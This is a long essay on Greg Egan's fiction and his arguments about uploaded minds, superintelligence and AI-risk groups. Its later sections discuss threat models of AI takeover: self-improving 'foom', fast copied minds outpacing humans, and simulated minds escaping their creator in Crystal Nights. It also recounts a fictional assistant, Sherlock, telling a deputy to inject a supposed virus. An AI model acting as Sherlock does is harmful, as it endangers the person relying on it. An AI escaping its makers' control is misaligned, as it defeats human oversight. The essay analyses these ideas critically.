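# Greg Egan on uploaded minds, superintelligence and AI risk: his fiction, his arguments and how they have held up

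## Greg Egan and the uploaded minds of Permutation City and Diaspora

Greg Egan is an Australian science fiction writer whose stories tend to start from an idea in physics, mathematics or the philosophy of mind and pursue its consequences even when they become uncomfortable. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Egan, Greg* ranks him with Ted Chiang as perhaps the field's most rigorous author of speculations. He was born in Perth in 1961, took a degree in mathematics and worked as a programmer, mostly in support of medical research, before turning to writing full time in 1992, as he told Farr (1997) in the *Piffle interview*.

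Two of Egan's novels, *Permutation City* (1994) and *Diaspora* (1997), are about uploads, which are minds copied from brains and run as software. If the copy is good enough, the program has the person's memories and temperament and believes it is that person. Some readers hope this will happen, and in 2009 Russell Blackford, interviewing Egan for the magazine *Aurealis*, called him something of an icon for transhumanists, people who want technology to carry humanity past its biological limits. Egan answered that all science fiction writers gloss over how their technology would work, and that even the careful ones choose what lets them tell the story they want. He told David Conyers, who interviewed him for *Albedo One* the same year, that he makes "choices that suit the story at hand" and is almost never trying to map out the future.

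### Waking up as a Copy

In *Permutation City*, an uploaded person is called a Copy. Technicians scan a person's brain and body in enough detail to rebuild them as a program, which wakes up in a simulated room. The prologue, set in June 2045, describes the engineering in detail (Egan, 1994). The software models the body down to subcellular resolution, with the neurons modelled most finely. Coffee works on a Copy because the model includes the original brain's caffeine receptors. The software computes as little as it can of everything else. It traces light rays backwards from the Copy's simulated retinas and computes detail only where he is looking. When he turns his back on a Bosch poster, it is reduced to a single grey rectangle. The street outside is a recording, and its pedestrians are as hard as steel and cannot be stopped.

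Even with these savings in computation, a rich Copy runs seventeen times slower than a living brain. Computing time is sold on a market, and a Copy survives only as long as somebody pays for it. Farnell (2000) points out in *Attempting Immortality* that poorer Copies gather in "slow clubs", where their subjective time runs even further behind the world's.

In Permutation City, ninety-eight per cent of Copies are made from the very old and the terminally ill, who have nothing else left to try. Fifteen per cent of these Copies choose to shut themselves down, usually within hours of waking. Among Copies of young, healthy people who were scanned out of curiosity, all of them do. Egan invented these figures, but there is an argument behind the gap between them. Paul Durham, the obsessive at the centre of the book, prepares for each scan by telling himself that whatever happens to the Copy, he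 will still be outside, free, with his flat and his girlfriend. The Copy remembers this reassurance but gets no benefit from it. Four Copies of Durham quit within fifteen subjective minutes. Before waking the fifth, Durham has someone disable the exit. When the Copy tries to leave by pulling the release lever on a simulated parachute, it finds a note from Durham inside. Durham had thought himself incapable of doing such a thing to another person, but he had not thought of the Copy as a person.

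Software can also rewrite itself. Peer, a poor Copy who was once a man called David Hawthorne, changes his tastes, his body and his past at will, and gives himself new passions at random to fill the time. He ends up describing himself as an endless series of people joined by a thin thread of memory. Thomas Riemann, a banker, instead holds on to his original's guilt over a crime. He refuses to see himself as an innocent successor and, as the review in Reactor puts it, sends a cloned self to hell. If Peer can replace every trait he has, then saying that Hawthorne survived means only that someone remembers having been Hawthorne. Egan does not settle whether that is enough, and he may think there is nothing to settle. Talking to Blackford about a real man who had lost his memory at 37, he agreed with the philosopher Mary Warnock that there is no right answer to whether such a man is still the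 same person.

### Counting to ten, and the dust theory

Durham wants a collaborator inside the machine for a set of experiments on time and consciousness. The central one goes roughly like this:

1. The computer runs the Copy in the ordinary way, one state after another, while he counts aloud to ten. He notices nothing odd.
2. The computer then jumps straight to the Copy's state at the tenth second and works backwards, producing the ninth second, then the eighth, and so on down to the start.
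3. The Copy again experiences himself counting from one to ten, in order. The state in which he speaks the word "seven" already contains the memory of "one" to "six", whether or not the machine has got round to those moments yet.
4. Further trials scatter the computation in space as well as in time. He still counts to ten.

The Copy reasons that if neither the order nor the location of his states affects what he experiences, then only the relations between the states matter. But any large enough collection of unrelated events will contain some set that has those same relations when picked out and ordered in the right way. He concludes that the computer is unnecessary, and that his experience would assemble itself from the "dust" of random events, as would every other possible experience, along with a universe to go with it. In his review of *Permutation City*, Danny Yee (1995) points out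 that once only mathematical relationships count, there is no important difference between the actual and the possible. Durham acts on the idea by selling rich Copies a place in a simulated universe. He starts the universe on ordinary hardware, then lets the hardware stop, expecting the universe to continue without it.

The most obvious objection is to the jump in step 2. *Dust*, a web page at the University of York whose author disbelieves the theory, objects that nobody could calculate the final state, "complete with memories", without first calculating the states that lead up to it. Egan agrees in *The Dust Theory*, a question-and-answer page he put on his website in 2007, where he calls the jump almost certainly impossible for anything as complicated as a brain and body. A reader had told him about Hashlife, an algorithm that can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life,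 a simple grid-based simulation, but he doubts that it would give any useful shortcut for a Copy. He offers a version that could work, in which the computer calculates the intermediate states in a scrambled encoding, uses them to reach the tenth second, and then produces the normal states in any order. But this version still runs the ten seconds forward once, and the dispute is over whether that scrambled calculation was already an experience.

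Egan also concedes a worse problem, which is that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's final state follows from his initial state, so he will report a normal count to ten however the machine shuffled the work, and would do so even if the shuffling had destroyed his experience. Durham's Copy reflects on this but carries on in case something surprises him. The experiments therefore amount to a thought experiment, which can test whether our beliefs are consistent but cannot supply an experimental result.

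Some readers also doubt step 4, because in every trial a real machine produced the states, and each state depended on an earlier one. Random dust has no such dependence. On this view, consciousness needs causal links between its moments, so the inference fails when it removes the computer. Egan answers that, under the dust theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states. That keeps the theory consistent, but it gives no reason to accept it to anyone who thinks causality is more than correlation. This seems to be the central disagreement, and more trials with the counting rearranged will not settle it.

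Egan's own objection is empirical. An observer needs only enough order to hold a mind together, so arrangements of the dust in which the observer's surroundings are chaotic outnumber those with uniform physical laws, by a factor he puts in the billions. If all these arrangements are real, a typical observer should see chaos. We see the same simple laws wherever we look, so the "pure" theory is probably false. Geoff Smith (2000) had made the same argument on a mailing list seven years earlier. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *getting over dust theory* suggests, in the theory's defence, that lawful worlds may contain a higher density of observers. That would require a rule for weighting some arrangements more heavily than others, which the pure theory lacks. Adding one means admitting that something besides the dust is at work, which is more or less what Egan suspects. He takes the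 theory "not very seriously", though he has yet to hear a purely logical refutation that convinces him.

A smaller flaw came to light in 2009. Durham has lived through episodes in which he seemed to be a Copy, was shut down, and woke to find some other explanation of what he remembered. He wants a universe in which that cannot happen, so he starts his in a "Garden of Eden" state. The universe is a cellular automaton, a grid that a fixed rule *R* updates step by step, and a Garden of Eden state *G* is one that no earlier state leads to, so there is no *F* with *R*(*F*) = *G*. Durham thinks that anyone inside who could trace history back to *G* would have the only possible account of his past. But the mathematician Yair Glasner pointed Egan to Moore and Myhill's theorem that such a *G* exists if and only if there are two different states *H*₁ and *H*₂ with *R*(*H*₁) = *R*(*H*₂). Any rule that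 allows a state with no predecessor therefore also allows a state with more than one, so tracing history backwards need not give a unique past. This undermines Durham's proof of his own sanity but doesn't affect the dust theory.

### How the city ends, and how Farnell reads it

Durham's universe also contains the Autoverse, a simulated world with its own simplified chemistry, for which a programmer named Maria Deluca has designed the seed of a biosphere. Over a very long time the seed evolves into the Lambertians, intelligent insect-like creatures who think in swarms. The Copies go to tell them who made their world, but the Lambertians reject the idea of a creator and find a physics of their own that explains everything without one. This explanation overrides the Copies' own, and their city falls apart.

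Farnell reads this as a contest between two research programmes. The Copies resemble top-down artificial intelligence, which imitates a finished human mind, while the Lambertians resemble artificial life, which starts from simple rules and lets complexity grow. The Copies have exchanged real bodies for images of bodies, so Peer can pull out his own beating heart and feel nothing that matters. They also cope badly with endless time: Peer dissolves into a series of selves, Riemann punishes himself for ever, and Durham has had enough after twenty-five lives. On Farnell's account, artificial life wins and immortality is a mirage, though he grants that the ending leaves the Copies' fate open and speaks of Egan's "dedicated ambivalence".

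He is good on money and boredom, but the argument about bodies is weaker. It draws on Roger Penrose, the physicist who holds that consciousness needs something no algorithm can supply, and Egan had told Carlos Pavón (1998) that Penrose's intuition had misled him. The prologue is also evidence against the argument, because Durham's Copy feels the sun on his skin and finds that his body, simulated or not, does not want to stop existing. Egan later explained the ending as his "not very rigorous" attempt to dramatise the worry about order, which is that our universe is more coherent than the dust theory requires, so some deeper principle must be operating. His explanation doesn't settle what the book means, but the collapse of the city is only weak evidence that he thinks uploads are doomed or unreal.

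Farnell barely touches on what Egan regrets most about the novel, the evolution of the Lambertians from microbes. This would have meant billions of sentient creatures struggling and dying, and Egan came to think that anyone who did it on purpose would be "utterly morally bankrupt".

### Growing a citizen

*Diaspora* opens with another, more careful way to make a mind from scratch. The year is 2975, and most people live as citizens of polises, computers that each house a society of conscious software. *Orphanogenesis* (Egan, 1997), the first chapter, which was also published as a separate story, follows the growth of a citizen called Yatima, who has no parents and no human original.

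The process starts with a mind seed, a digital counterpart of a genome. It has a billion six-bit fields, each holding one of sixty-four instruction codes. Some fields build the architecture that every mind needs, and only one code works in each. Others set known traits such as temperament. The rest are unexplored, and nobody can say what a new code would do there without running every computation the altered seed would run, which amounts to growing the mind. The conceptory, the non-sentient program that makes citizens, picks Yatima's traits at random and also changes a thousand of the unexplored fields. It makes orphans partly to find out what such changes do.

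The seed then develops much as an embryo does. Its instructions lay down a pattern in memory, and copies of the seed follow different instructions depending on where they sit in the pattern, so that regions specialise. Pulses run through the connections, and which pathways survive depends on which pulses arrive together. The half-built mind begins to pull images and words from the polis library. It learns to recognise a lion, then to expect what lions do, and eventually it describes a scene as "Lion chasing antelope", though it still has no notion of itself.

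Yatima becomes self-aware by meeting other people. It builds models of three citizens and of a puzzling fourth figure whose movements it can always predict. It works out that others have beliefs, and that these can differ from its own. Eventually its model of the fourth figure's thoughts turns out to be identical to all its own thoughts, the redundant copy drops away, and Yatima can say "I know what I'm thinking." The conceptory, checking the mind's structure for the 5,023rd time, finds that it meets the polis's definition of self-awareness and gives up all power over it. Until then the conceptory could have ended the process at the first sign of damage, but now nobody may interfere without Yatima's consent, even if Yatima goes mad.

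The story commits Egan to the fairly definite view that selfhood is a structure a system can acquire in stages, whether or not it was ever biological. The instructions are fictional, and no one has grown a mind from them.

The citizens share the solar system with two minorities. According to Kirkus Reviews, gleisners are software minds in robot bodies who insist on dealing with the physical universe in real time, and fleshers are the biological humans who survive in enclaves on Earth. The three groups get along mostly because they want different things. In the opening chapter, gleisners use a laser to nudge an asteroid that might hit Earth in three hundred thousand years. The citizens watch as if it were a fireworks display, and one remarks that an impact would not matter much to them because they have backups all over the solar system. The fleshers have no backups, and later in the book,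 when radiation from colliding neutron stars ravages the Earth, many refuse an offer of uploading that they suspect is a trick.

The citizens of Diaspora treat being software as normal. In a passage that a reader has copied out on BookWyrm, a clone of Yatima starts up inside a borrowed robot and considers its position. Strictly, it has no past of its own, only "forged memories and a secondhand personality". But it feels as if it had stepped from one landscape into another, and it carries on, whereas Durham's Copy, in much the same position, tried to shut himself down.

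Egan deliberately changed the point of view between *Permutation City* and *Diaspora*. He told Marisa O'Keeffe (1998) that in the first book people are only beginning to copy themselves and find it traumatic, whereas by the start of the second a civilisation has lived this way for nine hundred years. He wanted an insider who finds it normal, without "an existential crisis every five minutes", and he expected some readers to find that more disturbing than the crises. One reviewer complained that he had skipped the philosophical problems of copying a personality. Egan thought the complaint might be reasonable, but he had already covered those problems in earlier work. Yatima's calm is no evidence that a copy is the same person, however, because people raised among copies would feel calm about it either way.

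### Seventeen times slower, eight hundred times faster

The change in attitude comes with a change in speed, which matters a lot to who has power over whom. A Copy runs at one seventeenth of real time, while a citizen can run at about 800 times real time. The date at the head of *Orphanogenesis* gives a rough check on the second figure. 15 May 2975 falls about 23.4 trillion tau after the polis calendar began in 2065, and a tau is one second of a citizen's experience. About 28.7 billion ordinary seconds pass in that time, so a citizen experiences some 814 tau per second.

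In one day, a living human experiences twenty-four hours, a Copy about an hour and twenty-five minutes, and a citizen 800 days, or more than two years. A citizen therefore runs 17 × 800 = 13,600 times as fast as a Copy. If the two could meet across the novels, a greeting that lasted one minute for the Copy would last over nine days for the citizen.

Copies are lonely because they run seventeen times slower than living people. A visit that lasts five hours for a Copy takes eighty-five hours of a relative's time, so most families send video recordings instead. When Durham speaks to his Copy, the Copy hears a squeak and has to wait for a slowed-down replay. The citizens of *Diaspora* run so fast that the physical world seems frozen to them. Yatima, still half-formed, comes across a live view of lions on the savanna, sees nothing move, and loses interest. Citizens can choose to slow down and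 talk to fleshers, who depend on their patience to do so. Copies can't choose to speed up, so they depend on the patience of the living.

We can't infer from these figures how fast an upload would really run. A seventeenfold slowdown suits a story about isolation, and an 800-fold speedup suits one about a civilisation that has left biology behind. Whatever the actual numbers, if minds run at very different speeds, the slower ones will struggle to take part in the faster ones' affairs.

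Egan makes conditional claims of this kind confidently. He told Blackford, "If we become software, we will make backups," and he called his basic ideas about how uploaded people could alter themselves logically unavoidable. He told Pavón that in *Diaspora* he was trying to be honest about "what the future's likely to hold." That is partly a forecast, but the reason he gave was another conditional claim, that people with the power to reshape themselves will not spend century after century imitating us.

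A novelist can work out such consequences rigorously, and a reader can check them, as Glasner did, but this is not evidence for the premise. Egan admitted to O'Keeffe that he had glossed over the difficulties of scanning, which would mean measuring trillions of connections between neurons and perhaps which genes are active in every cell. He did not expect to live to see it done. He does believe himself that if humanity flourished for ten thousand years, it would surely find some way to become as robust as uploading would make it, but he gives no date and allows that the way might be something better than uploading. One transhumanist wrote to him that it was criminal for any intelligent person to work on anything else, since those who had failed to hurry uploading along were responsible for every death before it arrived. Egan called this attitude "stupendously naive", though he says he is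 as much in favour of universal immortality as anyone.

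## Satire of AI-risk groups in Zendegi and Death and the Gorgon

Many of the readers who took Egan's uploads seriously also thought that an AI might surpass its makers, and around 2008 Egan began satirizing people like them in his fiction. One target was the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which hoped to build a self-improving AI that would be good for humanity. Another was Overcoming Bias, a blog about rational thinking where Yudkowsky wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson. Egan later targeted effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in particular its longtermist wing, which gives priority to the far future. Zack M. Davis, who admits to belonging to this subculture, writes in *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*, a review on the forum LessWrong, that its factions hate each other's guts but share a history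 and many of the same people.

### What Yudkowsky took from Diaspora

Egan's fiction strongly influenced these circles. A 2010 LessWrong post, *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, quotes Yudkowsky calling *Permutation City* the best science fiction book ever written. It also quotes him saying that *Diaspora* "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity", the point at which self-improving technology advances beyond what humans can foresee.

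Some of that effect was disagreement. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length plan for a benevolent AI, praises the novel's future as one of the most unusual in science fiction but argues that it could not last. Everyone in it is "far too human", and nobody is a superintelligence. He also objects that Egan doesn't explain why the polises live in peace. If attack is stronger than defence, a single aggressor can destroy the rest, and if defence is stronger, some polis may torture trillions of its own citizens with nobody able to stop it.

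Yudkowsky compares the founding of new polises to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. Suppose, for illustration, that each new polis has an independent one per cent chance of being an aggressor. The chance that none of the first three hundred is an aggressor is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about five per cent. The assumption of independence is weak, because established polises might inspect newcomers or band together against them.

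His own answer was the "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System and refuse any command to hurt someone. It would offer every living human a choice between staying on Earth and uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. He accepted that the plan would fail if no single entity could be trusted with so much power. He liked to describe the Singularity as setting off an "Introdus", Egan's word for the mass move into the polises, and he called his AI "ve", the pronoun Egan gives Yatima. But his reading list recommends the novel chiefly for "dissipating future shock". He had taken Egan's picture of life after uploading and added a benevolent superintelligence to run it, and Egan later mocked that addition.

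### Breeding minds in Crystal Nights

Egan had come to think that anyone who deliberately evolved sentient creatures would be morally bankrupt, a view he gave when expressing regret about the Lambertians. His story *Crystal Nights* (2008) is about a man who does this. Daniel Cliff made his first billion from a social network for children under three and now owns an optical processor far faster than anything else on Earth. He tries to hire Julie Dehghani, an AI researcher, who tells him that speed won't help someone who doesn't know what to build. Cliff replies that evolution has produced consciousness once and can do so again, more quickly. She turns him down because evolution works through failure and death, and this time somebody would be inflicting them on purpose.

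Cliff finds a less scrupulous collaborator, Lucien Crace, and they fill a simulated planet with crab-like creatures called Phites. Phites' bodies are made of beads large enough for them to see and rearrange, so they can study and copy one another's anatomy. Cliff keeps the groups that show promise and deletes the rest, on one occasion ten million at once. Within eighteen months the Phites can work out what other Phites know. To push them towards language, he and Crace blight their crops and offer new foods that they can get only by planning and cooperating. Hundreds of millions of tribes starve. Eventually the survivors begin to talk, and Cliff finds grief in a list of their topics.

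Cliff abolishes death that night. The processor has no room for an immortal population that keeps growing, so he also abolishes birth. The Phites go on trying to sculpt children out of beads that no longer come to life. Software called the Thought Police stops their laments from spreading and promotes the ideas Cliff wants. He feels sorry for the Phites more than once, but at nearly every step he tells himself that he had no choice.

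Cliff's excuse is that he is in a race. He believes that whoever builds such minds first will be unstoppable, and that if he holds back, someone worse will win. Dehghani asks how the existence of his project would stop this worse person from running another. Cliff could answer that the winner would have the power to stop everyone else. But that would justify the project only if he won and then controlled what he had made, and he fails to control it. Primo, the first Phite to learn the truth, objects more simply that if Cliff lacked the machine he needed, he could have waited for it or left the job to his grandchildren.

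The Phites learn to improve their own brains and adopt a language that Cliff's linguists cannot decode in six months. Cliff gives them laboratory instruments in the real world, hoping that they will design themselves better hardware and later make him immortal. In less than a day they overtake human physics, create a small universe of their own and leave for it, taking the processors with them. The burst of energy burns sixty per cent of Cliff's body. The story ends with him in a hospital bed, planning a private universe and wondering who will do the work there.

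Up to the escape, the story is close to what people who fear AI describe, with makers losing control of minds that think millions of times faster than they do. The difference is that the Phites want to get away, and Cliff's injuries are incidental. Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), a round-up of reviews from the British Science Fiction Association's magazine, quotes one reviewer who thought of *Frankenstein* and couldn't help but cheer when the creatures forged their own destiny. It is easy to cheer because Egan gave them that motive. Minds that wanted the Earth's matter for themselves could have begun the same way, and Cliff would have had no better chance of stopping them. The story makes a strong case against breeding minds through suffering, and against people who treat being in a race as permission for anything, but it shows much less about how dangerous the resulting minds would be.

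### A father's stand-in in Zendegi

*Zendegi* (2010) is set mostly in Iran, in 2012 and then in 2027 and 2028. Martin Seymour, an Australian journalist who has stayed in Tehran, is raising his six-year-old son, Javeed, after his wife's death when he learns that he has cancer. His friend Omar will take Javeed in, and Martin trusts Omar's kindness but worries about his prejudices. Martin and Javeed play together in Zendegi, a virtual-reality games system whose name is Persian for "life", and Martin wants a version of himself to stay there so that Javeed can still hear his father's views. In a review, Bormgans (2022) calls bias the heart of the narrative and admires how Egan examines it through Martin without blaming anyone.

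Nobody in the novel can scan a whole living brain in the detail that uploading needs. Nasim Golestani, who once worked on maps of the brain and now works for Zendegi, has a cruder method called side-loading. It works roughly as follows:

1. She starts with a generic model brain, pieced together from maps of many donated brains.
2. Martin lies in a scanner while the system shows him scenes and prompts him to remember, imagine and react.
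3. Software adjusts the model until its responses to the same prompts resemble his.

They call the result the Proxy. It is trained on Martin's responses, without a complete record of his brain. If the sessions never touch on some part of his character, the Proxy uses whatever the generic brain supplies instead, and neither Martin nor Nasim can easily tell where those gaps are.

In the test, a stand-in for Javeed makes a bigoted remark, and the Proxy loses its temper in a way that Martin cannot accept. It shares his hatred of bigotry, which he wanted to pass on, but lacks enough of his restraint. Martin gives up the plan and has to leave his son to Omar after all.

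The novel concludes that anyone who wants to make something human should make it whole. One reason is the safety of the people who rely on it, since an imitation of a father that has his anger but not his self-control is worse for a child than no father. The other is that the software itself might suffer. Egan had told O'Keeffe in 1998 that he worried we might create conscious programs and make them suffer without realizing it. Making a half-finished person seems a likely way to do this, because its makers can always tell themselves that it is only an imitation.

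*Zendegi* ridicules people who worry about AI, even though the same novel shows that Egan thought people could do serious harm by building minds carelessly. He worried that the software and the people who depended on it could be harmed, while the Singularity Institute worried that software could become powerful enough to decide everyone's future.

### Caplan's blog and the five billion dollars

The ridicule begins with Nate Caplan, who introduces himself to Nasim by telling her his IQ is 160. He offers her half a million dollars to make him the first person she uploads, and as she closes the door on him he shouts the address of his blog, Overpowering Falsehood. The LessWrong post identifies the name as a reference to Overcoming Bias. It also suggests contrasting Caplan, who wants a copy so that he can survive, with Martin, who wants one for somebody else's sake.

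The larger target is the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project. The forum post *Greg Egan's 2010 novel, Zendegi, has a few scenes satirizing rationalists* quotes several scenes involving it. A rich man named Churchland, whom uploading enthusiasts have already persuaded that digital resurrection is near, explains that the Project will build an AI able to design a better successor, which will design a better one still, and so on. He says that within weeks or perhaps hours, this will produce a being with godlike powers, which will probably take apart most of the Solar System to build a computer, though it may spare the Earth. He adds that if the Project holds back, Al Qaeda might build one first.

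Much of the satire exaggerates only slightly. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected AIs to pass the human level very quickly, planned to divide up the Solar System while leaving the Earth for those who preferred it, and warned that banning AI would give the advantage to rogue states and factions.

Egan is less fair fifteen years later in the story, when a spokesman named Esch promises a "Class Three Emergent Godlet" within five years. An interviewer asks how anyone can be sure that it will be kind. Esch replies that each Godlet will by definition exceed the last in both intelligence and benignity. Yudkowsky had written a treatise because he did not think an AI would be benign by definition. He warned in it that the harm from failure could be arbitrarily large, and that most forms of AI built without his safeguards could end in human extinction. Esch's promise is closer to what Yudkowsky thought would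 follow if the safeguards worked. In that case, he saw no good reason for the AI not to race at full speed towards superintelligence.

Churchland leaves the Project his fortune in the hope of immortality and dies disappointed. The Project turns five billion dollars into "padded salaries and empty verbiage". The LessWrong post leaves open whether Egan means the Project's staff to be swindlers or to have fooled themselves. The satire would be sharper if they had fooled themselves, because people who sincerely expect a god within five years can keep expecting one indefinitely and will need money the whole time.

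A reviewer quoted in the post found all this "a bit feeble", saying that Egan has always struggled to portray people he disagrees with, and is too nice to be nasty and not accurate enough to be a good mimic. The criticism fits the portrayal of Caplan, which is little more than a boast and a web address, but Churchland's speech is better mimicry than the reviewer allows. In the forum thread, where most commenters already disliked the rationalists, one said the scenes expressed their feelings about AI better than they could have. People seem to have judged the jokes largely by what they already thought of the targets.

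### The lottery in Death and the Gorgon

"Death and the Gorgon" appeared in *Asimov's* at the start of 2024, when software that could hold a conversation already existed. Beth, a small-town sheriff in Colorado, investigates the destruction of a vault in an old mine, where a cryonics company had stored about a hundred frozen heads, hoping to revive their owners. Many of the dead had won their places in a lottery for the terminally ill run by Optimized Giving (OG), a charity concerned with the future of humanity. Beth and a colleague at the FBI come to suspect that OG was recruiting dying people as assassins and rewarding them with a chance of revival, and that a rival gang destroyed the vault in revenge.

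Beth's deputy, Ken, adores Sherlock, the department's trial AI assistant. They banter, and Sherlock writes a rap song about their partnership. Ken goes undercover as DarkCardinal, a terminally ill man whom OG might recruit, and Sherlock supplies his lines as he talks. His OG contact hands him a vial that supposedly holds a deadly virus and tells him to inject it to prove his loyalty. Sherlock advises him that DarkCardinal would think about it for a while and then go ahead, so Ken puts the needle in his vein.

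This may well be right as a prediction about DarkCardinal. Ken had asked what his character would do, and a human expert on cults might have given the same answer. But a human partner listening in would have noticed that it was Ken's arm and told him to stop. Sherlock doesn't really understand what will happen if somebody acts on its words, and Ken has forgotten this because it talks like a friend. The scene works better than most of the jokes about OG because it supports the distrust it recommends with a reason that readers can check.

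Davis concedes that much of the satire is accurate. OG spends nothing on climate change because it doesn't think climate change threatens humanity's existence, and he says the same is true of the real movement. OG also equates any delay in colonising space with murdering the people who will never exist as a result. Davis calls this a somewhat uncharitable summary of *Astronomical Waste*, an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. "Somewhat" is too mild, since Bostrom concludes, as Davis notes, that ensuring colonisation happens matters more than making it happen soon. The murders in the story are invented, but Davis reads them as a comment on the belief that good ends justify bad means, and points out that effective altruist organisations took money from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose business, FTX, was a fraud.

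Davis complains that the story mocks ideas without arguing against them. Egan's narrator describes Anna, a bright teenager who picked up fears on online forums about conquering AIs, simulated universes and aliens who take the galaxy before we do. The narrator calls these stale clichés from old science fiction and says Anna could have had fun debunking them, but the narrator never debunks any. Davis objects that having a criticism is different from asserting that one could exist, and that an idea isn't false because novelists had it first.

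He makes an exception for one image, in which Beth compares people who think they can control the happiness of the next trillion years to a child who imagines breaking the light barrier by twirling an enormously long rope. If the rope were perfectly rigid and a million miles long, one turn every thirty-three seconds would move its far end faster than light. A real rope bends, so the far end doesn't follow the hand. Likewise, Davis says, even if the future is vast, it would be surprising if a charity today could steer it, and nobody should accept that it can just because the stakes are high. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, since some present actions do have lasting effects and extinction would be one of them, but it does show that longtermists need to prove that actions today can steer the distant future. Egan also objects in his non-fiction to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous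 stakes.

Davis partly answers his own complaint in a footnote, conceding that counterarguments would take up a lot of words without advancing the story. Satire doesn't have to argue. It can show how a group talks, what its members will excuse, and how they keep their faith while a deadline slips for fifteen years, but it can't show that their beliefs are false. Even if murderers ran every charity concerned with AI risk, AI would be just as dangerous. At most, "Gorgon" gives readers who relied on the group's word a reason to look for other evidence.

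Davis is also puzzled by the ending, in which Beth reflects on how hard it is to get useful help from a computer against "the fools who believe that they're going to be omnipotent". He takes this to be Egan's view as well as hers, and finds it strange from a writer whose software minds do engineering on an astronomical scale. The citizens of *Diaspora*, who run at 800 times human speed, could surely have wiped out the fleshers. Davis adds that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other eminent academics have signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Their signatures make it hard to treat belief in that risk as the mark of a cult, though they don't prove that the danger is real.

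Egan could reply that he never forecast the polises, and that being fast is far from being omnipotent. But he has expressed his contempt for the group directly, not only through his characters. When someone on Twitter said it was funny how much the LessWrong crowd liked his books, he answered that some of them still liked the "early, funny ones", which "predate the cult and hence devote no time to mocking it."

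## Egan's arguments against superintelligence and AI risk, and the replies

Egan has also argued with these groups in his own name, mostly in interviews and blog comments between 2008 and 2011. In April 2008 Blackford asked on his blog whether the word "transhumanism" had picked up too much baggage. In *On the baggage of transhumanism* (2009), Blackford recalls that Egan's worldview was very close to Blackford's own, but that Egan called the label "a useful filter to identify crackpots". Egan allowed that this might be unfair to a tiny proportion of transhumanists. The thread ran to 185 comments, many as long as blog posts. Egan gave a calmer account of his views on minds when Blackford interviewed him for *Aurealis* later that year.

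### A very large notebook

When Blackford asked about the blows that science has dealt to human pride since Copernicus, Egan replied that he thinks they have a limit. A Turing-complete computer can be programmed to do any calculation that any other computer can do, given enough time and memory. Egan said in the *Aurealis* interview that his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to external events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day.

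He suspects that something similar is true of minds. Other beings might think faster than we do or know more facts, but anyone who has mastered abstract reasoning uses the same general-purpose tools. If we met aliens from a billion-year-old culture, we could understand whatever they told us, given enough patience and "a very large notebook". His novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) contains a similar idea. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What To Do* (2011) had noticed it throughout his fiction and taken it for an assumption that made a certain kind of story possible, but in the interview Egan makes it clear that he believes it himself. His argument is by analogy, though, because understanding has no mathematical definition, as Turing completeness does.

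Blackford posted the passage on his blog under the title *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), and readers objected within a few comments. One wrote that earthworms also have neurons, so by the same argument they should understand us. But Egan's claim covers only minds that can reason abstractly, which earthworms can't. Another objected that understanding a complex relationship may require holding many parts of it in mind at once. Human memory is finite, and a notebook helps only up to a point. Somebody could check every line of an enormous proof without seeing why the result is true.

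A third commenter pointed out that two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka, ran on the same hardware but differed by about 400 Elo points. With that advantage, the stronger program should score about 91 per cent of the available points. The weaker program could have searched to any depth with unlimited time, but it lost because its time was limited.

Being able to follow a result also doesn't mean being able to find it. Suppose a proof has fifty steps, with ten possible moves at each. A reader checks fifty moves, while someone searching blindly may have to try 10⁵⁰ sequences. Mathematicians narrow the search, and how well someone does this is a large part of what we mean by intelligence. Egan's argument puts no limit on how much better than us another mind could be at it.

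Egan could reply that, with enough paper, a person could carry out the better searcher's program by hand. That is true, but the person might be like the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who produces good answers in Chinese by following rules, without understanding them. If following rules in this way counts as understanding, the universality claim stands but is very weak. If it doesn't, Egan needs another reason to think we could understand everything.

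The bigger problem is the exception he made for real time, because a struggle for power involves many external events that need a prompt response. A million copies of a mind no cleverer than a good human engineer, each thinking 800 times as fast as a person (roughly the speed of a citizen in *Diaspora*), would do 800 million person-years of thinking in a year, or about 2.2 million in a day. If the work could be divided perfectly, a project that took ten thousand people ten years would take them a little over an hour.

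Real work can't be divided like that, because steps that have to happen in order gain only the factor of 800. One person's forty years of thought would still take eighteen days, and a month-long experiment would still take a month. The hardware would also have to do the work of 800 million human-speed minds. But copying matters even without speed. A million minds running seventeen times slower than people, like the Copies in *Permutation City*, would still do about 59,000 person-years of thinking a year.

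None of these minds needs to think anything that Egan couldn't follow with his notebook. The commenter on *What To Do* who made this point added that AIs might coordinate far better than people do, and that growth rates changed enormously in the Industrial Revolution although human brains stayed the same. So even if Egan is right about universality, it gives us little protection. Another commenter there, who was unsympathetic, said Egan's key intuition in the 2008 thread was that people could keep up by using software tools without minds. This might work, but people would need the right tools in time, every time, against opponents who could use the same tools faster.

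### The AI that rewrites itself

Egan told Blackford he was amazed that some transhumanists wanted to hand the planet over to a benign superintelligence as quickly as possible, mainly to avoid being enslaved by a malign one. Either kind would start as a seed AI, a program clever enough to rewrite itself to become cleverer, including at rewriting itself. Egan accepted that such self-improvement breaks no law of physics or logic, but he said that people who had convinced themselves it was overwhelmingly likely were "waving their hands at close to the speed of light."

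Yudkowsky had given his reasons in late 2008, when he and Hanson debated on their blog whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or go "foom". He argued that people have improved their tools and institutions, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI could improve the part of itself that looks for improvements, so each gain would help it find the next. He also sees no reason why evolution should have reached the best possible design with the first species able to build a civilisation. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and he thinks it should be physically possible to build a mind a million times faster than ours, which would experience a subjective year every 31 seconds.

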